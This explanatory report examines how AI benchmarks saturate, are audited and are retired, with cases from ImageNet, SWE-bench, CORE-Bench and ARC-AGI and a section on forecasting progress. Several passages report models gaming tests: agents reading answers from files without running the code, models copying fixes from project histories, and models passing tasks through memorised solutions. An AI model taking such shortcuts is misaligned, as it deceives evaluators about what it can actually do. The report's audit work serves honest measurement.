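The annual ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, is the best-known test to end in success. Fei-Fei Li started the project, and Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, write that the contest ended once the best models reached superhuman accuracy, at 97.3% against about 95% for people. Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, give the official results. Classification allowed five guesses per photograph, while detection required models to find and outline every object of 200 kinds:

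| Year | Entries | Best classification error | Best detection score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 123 | 7% | 0.44 |
| 2015 | 157 | 3.6% | 0.62 |
| 2016 | 172 | 3.0% | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 115 | 2.3% | 0.73 |

Models passed the human figure in 2015, so passing it can't fully explain why the organisers stopped two years later. By then the yearly gains in classification had shrunk to less than a percentage point, and the number of entries had fallen by a third. The human figure was also a weak standard. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, credit it to a blog post by Andrej Karpathy and list "class unawareness", or not knowing that a category exists, among the causes of human error.

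The organisers also wanted the field to work on other problems. ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017) announced that the final workshop would focus on unanswered questions. Li and Deng illustrated one with a picture of a man weighing himself while someone behind him steps on the scale and others laugh. A model could label the people and the scale correctly without understanding why the scene is funny.

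It is fair to call the classification contest a success, but not the detection contest, which ended in the same year with a best score of 0.73. ImageNet (2017) moved all three contests, including one on video, to Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, rather than withdrawing the tests. Researchers kept using the photographs and so later found the faults in the labels. Ending a contest is easier to defend when others can still run the test and check whether the declared success was real.

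However, designers may not be free to choose when to retire a test. Alex Berg, another of the organisers, said the team had tried to drop one part of the contest in 2014, but companies including Google and Facebook objected because they liked having a central benchmark.

### SWE-bench Verified: withdrawn because of its faults

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. The model receives a report of a problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code from before the fix. It isn't shown the tests used to grade its solution. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

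Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each task, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these 500 as a more reliable test and tied the test to the company's safety policy, which counted the ability to complete software tasks autonomously towards a model's risk level.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company noted that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, it took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the problem report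 never mentioned. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features beyond those in the report. One task described a single bug, but its tests also checked fixes for two others.

The 59.4% is a share of only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were those a strong model had trouble solving. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If all the others are sound, a perfect programmer without inside knowledge would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, less than three points above the best model. Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10%, which would have left much more room for improvement.

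OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, although a second model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. The experiment shows that the models had memorized some tasks, but it didn't measure how many points this added to their scores.

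Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the general argument that tests built from public data are invalid. Press (2026) points out that models score close to 0% on such tests at first, which they wouldn't if they had memorized the answers. This is a good defence of the early scores, but it is weaker for later models, whose developers could train on the same projects again after the benchmark made particular repairs well known.

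OpenAI could have deleted the 82 faulty tasks, but models would still have been trained on the rest. Withdrawing the benchmark was therefore justified for comparing the leading models. Epoch AI chose a milder option in *SWE-bench Verified*, which still lists results under the label "Flawed" and includes a dated history of changes to the set-up. Readers can still use the scores for older or weaker models, knowing the benchmark's flaws.

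### SWE-Bench Pro: a replacement with similar faults

When OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. OpenAI acknowledged that the new test wasn't perfect, but it had found fewer and milder signs of memorization, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory. These findings were evidence about contamination, but they did not show that the new test marked solutions fairly, and unfair marking had been OpenAI's other objection to the old benchmark.

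A day later, the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Anthropic's Claude. Many tests barely checked the feature they were meant to cover. One required the wrong behaviour because it was copied from the project before the developers noticed their mistake. The author asked readers "please, please, do not switch to SWE-Bench Pro". A commenter later audited the whole set, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, and said a report to the benchmark's repository had received no reply.

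Others adopted the test anyway. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) added it to its public dashboard, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes checking the set-up by reproducing GPT-5.4's published scores. A faulty test easily passes this check because the same faults affect both sets of scores.

In July 2026, OpenAI published its own audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two groups then reviewed these separately:

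| Reviewers | Method | Tasks judged broken |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | Agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, then the researcher decided | 200 (27.4%) |
| Software engineers | Five engineers judged each task before seeing the filter's analysis | 249 (34.1%) |

OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were faulty and retracted its recommendation. That suggests a ceiling near 70%, but the best models had already reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. One reason for the gap is that some faults don't lower scores, such as tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Counting only the other faults puts the ceiling at 75–77%, still below the top score. If the audit is right, the leading model passed some tasks that an honest solution should fail.

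Models could have done this by guessing unstated requirements or remembering the original code, and some copied it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because models were finding the solutions in the projects' stored histories. The firm replaced it with DeepSWE, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the firm's index, overtaking Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

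OpenAI did not name a replacement this time. It asked for tests that experienced developers write from scratch, because the tests in real projects check for one particular fix and often reject equally good alternatives.

### CORE-Bench: what a solved test can still measure

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, make the most thorough case against what they call "retire-and-replace". They argue that designers who discard a test when accuracy stops separating models lose the chance to learn how well the models do the job. Their example is CORE-Bench Hard, whose 45 tasks give an AI agent the code and data behind a published paper. The agent must install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. After the best agents had nearly solved it, the team studied six other dimensions of performance:

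| Dimension | What the team did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Examined records of agents' work, with AI help | 15 task errors and 20 tasks with shortcuts |
| Generalization to new fields | Gave 12 agents 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics | Scores of 84–100%, with no reliable difference among the top five |
| Efficiency | Compared the agents' token use and cost | GPT-5.3-Codex matched the 97.4% of GPT-5.4 on its "high" setting for about 60% less money |
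| Reliability | Ran five agents five more times each and asked how confident they were | 93% average success, but 32% average confidence |
| Model versus harness | Ran three models in three harnesses each | GPT-5.4 on "medium" scored 94.9% in one harness and 51.3% in another |
| Help to people | Had five people reproduce results from 20 papers, with and without an agent | Working without an agent took 2.11 times as long |

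The faults in the tasks had been hard to find earlier because weaker agents got stuck before reaching them. Stronger agents discovered, for example, that they could read some answers from files in the folder without running the paper's code. Nadgir and colleagues corrected the tasks and added ten new ones to make a 39-task version. The best agent scored 100% on it, so the original high scores had not depended on the faults.

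The cost comparison is more informative on a solved test than on a hard one, where an agent may be cheap because it gives up early. When two agents both complete nearly every task, the cheaper one is the better buy. The agents' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating their successes from their failures, so a scientist could not use it to decide which results to check.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two harnesses, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Agents that found the cause of a problem and fixed it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the paper's code. A developer could use these findings to improve an agent even though the leading scores had stopped changing.

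Two of the six findings are weaker arguments for keeping the old test, because the team had to collect new material for both. The tasks from new fields came from outside CORE-Bench Hard. The team also removed five of these tasks after inspecting failures by the same 12 agents whose scores it then reported, which can only have helped the scores. With 19 tasks left, even a perfect score is statistically compatible with a true success rate of 83%.

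The experiment with people used different papers, and all five participants had co-written the study. It measured speed rather than correctness because nobody had independently verified the right results. It may underestimate the time saved, since five of the 25 sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with one did. The experiment provides useful evidence about AI assistance, but the team could have run it after retiring CORE-Bench.

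The old tasks produced the findings on validity, cost, reliability and harnesses, so a solved benchmark can still be worth running. Reliability will eventually saturate too, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Until then, a stricter rule, such as requiring five successes in a row, can restore some room for improvement. An agent with a 97.4% chance of solving each task would meet that rule 88% of the time if its failures were independent.

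### Old tests as alarms and as records

Developers can rerun a solved test to check that an update hasn't damaged an existing skill, but a small benchmark will detect only a large loss. Suppose that a model solves 38 of CORE-Bench's 39 tasks, and its successor fails six of those and still fails the other one. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes in the same direction would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Five would happen about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The score on a single run would therefore have to fall from 97% to 82% for the drop to be statistically significant. Engineers can investigate smaller drops by reading the record of each new failure and running the task again.

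A series of old scores also shows roughly when an ability arrived, and designers can use it to link the scales of old and later tests. But the date depends heavily on the harness. *CORE-Bench* (2024) reports that an agent built on GPT-4o solved 22.2% of the hard tasks, and only 8.9% when all three attempts had to succeed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives 26.7% for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Judging by these scores, there had been little progress in a year. But when Nadgir and colleagues later ran GPT-5 in a different harness on the corrected tasks, it scored 84.6%.

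Some of that gain comes from the corrections. But GPT-5.4's scores on identical tasks differed by 44 points between harnesses, which suggests that GPT-5 could already do much of this work when its official score was 26.7%. Dating the ability from the original scores would have placed it too late. Researchers could correct the date only because they could still run both the test and the old model.

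Researchers can also use an old test to answer questions it wasn't designed for. Two weeks after OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reported that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. METR cautions that the agents had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human programmer would. Still, the finding is better evidence of how useful AI programmers are than a slightly higher benchmark score would have been.

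### Deciding the rules in advance

Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to state, while building a benchmark, how they will revise, expand or retire it once the leading models become statistically indistinguishable. Their saturation index could serve as the trigger, but the rule would also have to specify the formula. On a 500-task test with top scores around 80%, the index reaches "high" when the first and fifth models are within about 7 points, or within 1.5 points if the formula uses the full number of tasks. The index can't distinguish a solved test from one on which progress has stalled, so reaching the trigger should start an audit rather than automatically retire the test.

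Some designers have adopted parts of such a rule. Scale AI said in advance which scores would lead it to publish its hidden arithmetic test, and LiveBench replaces its oldest and easiest tasks on a schedule. Nadgir and colleagues have promised to keep updating CORE-Bench as they find new faults, but they haven't stated a trigger. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a requirement that would apply from the first day, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

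Rules like these could have changed how OpenAI handled SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI found the benchmark's faults by examining the tasks that o3, released in April 2025, kept failing. A rule requiring an audit of tasks the best model repeatedly fails could have exposed the faults up to ten months earlier. OpenAI could then have published a second score without the faulty tasks while it looked for a replacement benchmark.

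The larger change would have been to SWE-Bench Pro. A trigger based on saturation would not have helped, because the tasks were already faulty when the best model scored 23.3%. An audit before the recommendation would have taken little work. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a random sample of 20 has a 96% chance of containing at least three broken ones and less than a 0.1% chance of containing none. Reviewers would still have had to recognise the faults, but the LessWrong post identified them within a day of the announcement.

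A published rule would also make it easier to trust a company that retires a test on which its own models compete. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the retraction came in the same week as the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. In Artificial Analysis's results, Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests, so OpenAI stood to gain if people stopped using the test. The independent audits suggest the decision was right anyway. If a rule had been published beforehand, outsiders could have checked whether the test met the conditions for withdrawal without weighing the company's motives.

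## The ARC puzzles: three versions and a hidden test set

AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019, and his team has since replaced them twice as models got better at them. The second version had harder puzzles in the same format, the third uses games instead of puzzles, and all three keep part of the test hidden. Because one team made these changes with one stated aim, ARC is a good case for examining whether a new version of a test measures further progress or just something else.

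### What the puzzles are meant to measure

A developer can make a system skilled at almost any known task by supplying enough training data, so Chollet did not want to measure skill. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a task that nobody has prepared it for. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe the format. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. Models receive the colours as digits. In this invented example, 0 is black, 3 is green and 4 is yellow:

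```
Input            Output
3 3 3 0 3 3 3    3 3 3 0 3 3 3
3 0 3 0 3 0 0    3 4 3 0 3 0 0
3 3 3 0 3 3 3    3 3 3 0 3 3 3
```

The rule is to paint yellow any space that a green line completely encloses. The ring on the right has a gap, so its inside stays black.

Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing one solution doesn't help with the next. Solvers need only ideas that children have by about age four, such as counting or the difference between inside and outside, not language or facts.

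The designers also require that people find the tasks easy. The times in this table come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on the third version:

| Version | Typical time for a person | Evidence that people can solve it |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 30 seconds per puzzle | Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 5 minutes per puzzle | At least two people solved each puzzle, out of 2 to 10 who tried |
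| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 8 minutes per completed game | At least two people completed each game, out of about 10 who tried |

For the second and third versions, the designers guarantee only that some untrained people can solve each task, according to AI Engineer's account of a talk by Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president. No single person has to be able to solve every task.

### ARC-AGI-1, from 2019 to 2024

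The first ARC contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winners solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did much worse. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that they went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024.

According to ARC Prize (2024), the best contest score rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. The key advance was test-time training, in which a system adjusts its neural network to the examples in each puzzle before answering. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles within a $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, so its training covered the format but not the hidden questions.

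ARC Prize had already planned a second version when it announced o3's result in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It promised that the new version would keep the format, stay easy for people and be harder for AI.

### ARC-AGI-2, from 2025 to 2026

The new puzzles required solvers to combine several rules, apply them in sequence or work out what a symbol stood for. The first scores eWeek lists were 0.0% for Claude 3.7, 0.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the 2025 contest, the best of 1,455 teams reached 24% on the private puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle.

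Commercial models could do better at a higher price. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq put the same model in a harness that had it repeatedly check and revise its solutions, which raised the score to 54% and the cost to $31 per puzzle, about 38 times as much.

The foundation published its 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the private puzzles and that three other teams also passed 85%, the foundation's target for its grand prize. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the system ran offline. The organisers had never sent these puzzles to an AI company, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the score.

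### Practising for a hidden test

As with other hidden tests, developers could still train their models on similar questions, and Chollet and colleagues found signs of this when they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think. Their prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid". The model used the colours that ARC assigns to 3 and 6, which strongly suggests that its training data included plenty of ARC material.

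The public puzzles could have taught Gemini this colour code, so the remark is not evidence that the private ones had leaked. The foundation is more worried that the two sets were too similar. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could exploit this similarity. The developer has a model invent ARC-style puzzles and try to solve them, checks the answers with a program, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, few rules in the hidden test would still be new to the model.

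The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq observed many models scoring much worse on the semi-private puzzles than on the public ones, which suggests memorization. Comparing the scores can't detect practice on similar puzzles, because that raises both. Chollet and colleagues believe such practice helped models on both versions, though they could not measure how much or tell whether developers had done it deliberately.

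### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

For the third version, the designers deliberately made the hidden tasks unlike the public ones. They set up a small game studio, which produced 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private games. The hidden games are harder and share few rules with the public ones. The team also considered a new game too similar to an existing one if a single program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

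The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy enough for the player to learn the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't matter.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people:

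level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

Here *a* is the model's number of actions and *h* is the median for the people who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the median person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Because the ratio is squared, a model gets little credit for trying everything until something works. Only moves in the game count, so a model doesn't lose points for thinking longer.

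Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15 and the last for 5/15. Suppose a model matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as they do on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, 67% here, so very efficient play on a few levels can't make up for failing another.

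At launch, four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game at a human pace would have scored 6.7%, so these four were struggling even with the introductory levels.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that each game was completed by at least two people, whereas the AI figure is an average efficiency score. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts by people at the public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on those games. The gap at launch was still enormous, but a model could outscore a typical person with a score far below 100%.

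After launch, the foundation also changed the human baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player, because one lucky run could set an unfairly strict standard. At the same time, it raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize estimated the combined effect at about half a point. It made that estimate when models scored almost nothing, and the easier baseline could raise the score of a model that completes every level by much more.

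### The dispute over the harness

By July 2026, OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI was puzzled, since the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Its staff examined the attempts and found two causes in the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of moves and the short notes in its replies, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, and the model lost the record of its early moves.

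OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other summarised a long history instead of cutting it off, which OpenAI calls compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that a test without these settings underestimates what its models can do, because the models are trained to work with them and customers use them.

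ARC Prize replied that it used one standard set-up, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. Its technical paper gives another reason, that a harness can contain its builders' intelligence as well as the model's. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness supplied a strategy that worked for some games, and the model could not find a strategy for the rest by itself.

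High scores from such harnesses can be hard to interpret for other reasons too. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the models themselves unchanged but had them write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. They also used only the public games, on which a program released by ARC Prize scores 100% by replaying human moves.

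These are good reasons to exclude a harness built for ARC, but OpenAI's two settings contained no information about the games. Chollet accepts this distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". The common standard may also have put OpenAI at a disadvantage. The Decoder describes a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

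OpenAI's result did not show that its model was better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, because the two were scored on different games. OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public games. Claude's official score of 30.2% came from the hidden games, which are harder and are the only ones ARC Prize uses for official scores.

The foundation now publishes two scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the standard harness carries forward the notes that a model chooses to keep. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for September 2026 on the semi-private games, with the total cost of each run to the nearest hundred dollars:

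| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

Runs cost less when Astra thought more, because it needed fewer moves and each move requires another call to the model. Preserved reasoning and higher effort also partly substituted for each other. Astra scored about the same at every effort level shown when its reasoning was preserved, but 24 points higher at maximum effort than at medium when it wasn't.

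Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but measuring efficiency only by actions leaves out cost. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers roughly $20 or less per game.

The December results confirm how much the harness matters. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. The two models are therefore about 20 points apart with the standard harness but less than 3 apart with the adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%. ARC-AGI-3 can still be used to rank models by how well they manage with only their own notes, but it is nearly useless for ranking them as customers would use them. The adapter scores are better evidence of what the models can do.

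### Did each fall mark a new ability?

The foundation thinks models needed real advances to solve the first two versions, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* agrees, calling them "real breakthroughs". The evidence is best for ARC-AGI-1. Scores barely moved between 2020 and 2024, although developers made language models vastly larger, and jumped only when models began to reason at length before answering. The foundation adds that models without such reasoning still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, even though their training data came from years when the public puzzles were freely available. Exposure to the puzzles was evidently not enough for models to do well on the test.

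But a high score doesn't always come from a general ability. Chollet and colleagues describe a network with 7 million parameters, tiny by modern standards, that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 although it can do little except such puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A result from a model such as o3 is more informative, because its developers did not build it only to solve puzzles.

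The case is weakest for ARC-AGI-2. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, connects its saturation with the coding agents that appeared in November and December 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). The timing fits, but models were improving on many other tests in those months, and Gemini's colour remark came from testing on ARC-AGI-2. Chen's 91.25% is impressive for a system built to solve ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show that the system could learn anything else.

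ARC-AGI-3 provides better evidence because its hidden games differ from the public ones. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote out each game's rules in its own compact logical shorthand and used them to plan. Zeng's team had to build a harness to make earlier models do something similar. However, a developer could train a model on thousands of invented games, which *ARC-AGI-3* describes as a form of overfitting that the foundation wants to discount. Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data, so they can't tell whether Astra had such practice.

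### Did each new version change the target?

The foundation calls the gap between AI and human intelligence "definitionally a moving target". Unlike the grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-3 requires players to explore and work out their own goals, and its scoring counts actions instead of correct answers. Models that had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2 scored below 1% on the new games. If the earlier puzzles had measured a general ability to learn new tasks, more of that ability should have carried over. Part of the drop occurred because the harness discarded the models' reasoning. But even with its reasoning retained, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games.

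In the foundation's defence, Chollet set a stopping point in advance. He wrote in December 2024 that general AI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. On this view, each version keeps the same aim but tests different abilities, because it is a new sample of the tasks that still meet that description. A low opening score is expected because the designers look for such tasks.

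This defence depends on tasks staying easy for people, and the standard for "easy" has loosened. The two people who tested ARC-AGI-1 solved nearly every task, while people failed most of their attempts at the public games of ARC-AGI-3. A test that people find harder is still legitimate, but failure on it is weaker evidence that AI lacks something ordinary people have.

ARC-AGI-4 may stretch the standard further. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027 and that it will test the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. If untrained people can solve those tasks in a short session, the new version will continue the search that Chollet described. Otherwise it will have a different target, because failing the tasks will no longer distinguish a model from most people.

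## Whether changing the test breaks forecasts of AI progress

Scores on each of the three ARC tests rose separately from near zero, so a forecaster can't simply join them into one curve. A new version can measure improvements in the best models that the old one would miss. But forecasters extrapolate from past scores, and replacing a test means starting a new record.

Test designers and forecasters give different weight to the disruption that changing a test causes. Adamczewski, who built MirrorCode, said on Epoch AI's podcast that he cares less about when models will saturate it than about describing what they can do at each level of difficulty. He accepted that saturation matters to people who want to keep tracking progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem of tracking progress, because most tests saturate within a few years or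 even months and no single one covers a long period. How much replacing a test disrupts forecasts depends largely on whether anyone can put the old and new scores on a common scale.

### How a ceiling hides progress

Ho and colleagues describe a model's score with a logistic formula:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the score as a fraction, θ is the model's ability, b is the test's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

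The formula assumes that a perfect model scores 100%. On many tests the ceiling is lower because of wrong answer keys, and a forecaster can allow for this by multiplying p by the ceiling. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the ceiling of MMLU at about 93%. Suppose that a test has this ceiling, that a = 1, and that the best model's ability rises by exactly one unit every year:

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain over the year |
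|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 25.0% | |
| 1 | 0 | 46.5% | 21.5 points |
| 2 | 1 | 68.0% | 21.5 points |
| 3 | 2 | 81.9% | 13.9 points |
| 4 | 3 | 88.6% | 6.7 points |
| 5 | 4 | 91.3% | 2.7 points |
| 6 | 5 | 92.4% | 1.1 points |

Someone who sees only the scores would conclude that progress had nearly stopped by year 6, although ability is growing as fast as ever. Real MMLU scores follow a similar curve. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Developers then largely stopped reporting MMLU results.

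A forecaster can try to undo the flattening by working backwards from the scores to ability. Near the top, however, the answer depends heavily on the assumed ceiling:

| Assumed MMLU ceiling | Implied gain in ability from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 units |
| 93% | 0.9 units |
| 91% | 1.8 units |

Lowering the assumed ceiling from 93% to 91% doubles the estimated progress. Few benchmarks have been audited well enough to determine the ceiling to within two points.

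Scores are equally uninformative near the bottom. With a = 1, a model needs to gain about 4.4 units of ability to go from 10% to 90%. Below that range, a large gain in ability adds only a point or two, so a very hard new test is of little use to forecasters until scores start to rise.

### How forecasts of benchmark scores have fared

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best scores that models would reach by June 2022 on tests including MMLU and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that models beat the predictions for both tests, and that the MATH score reached a level the forecasters had not expected until about 2025.

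Some later forecasts were too high. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods on past data. They then predicted scores by estimating from a model's release date how highly users would rate it against other models, and converting that rating into a benchmark score. They predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, predicted a score of 85% on the same test by the end of August 2025. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the best score that month was only 75%.

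*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast of METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of attempts. In January 2026 the best model had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra extended the trend, allowed for some acceleration and predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too low and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

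| What was forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 | 85% | 75% | too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, start of 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | too high |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 12 hours by February | too low, in Cotra's judgement |

Five forecasts are too few to establish a general bias, but the two that were too high both predicted scores that honest work could not have reached. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified implied that a perfect programmer without inside knowledge would score about 83.6%, and both predictions were above that. A score of 75% may also have reflected more skill than it seemed to, since a model whose successes were all on sound tasks would have solved about 90% of the sound tasks. The forecasters may have misjudged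 the highest achievable score rather than the models' ability.

Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours, but METR has warned that the task set on which Cotra based the forecast could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It therefore could not have distinguished a horizon of 24 hours from one of 40.

### Linking tests through shared models

If some models have taken both an old test and its replacement, their scores show how much harder the new test is. Suppose that a = 1 for both tests and that one model scores 90% on the old test and 10% on the new one. Rearranging the logistic formula gives:

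θ − b = ln(p / (1 − p))

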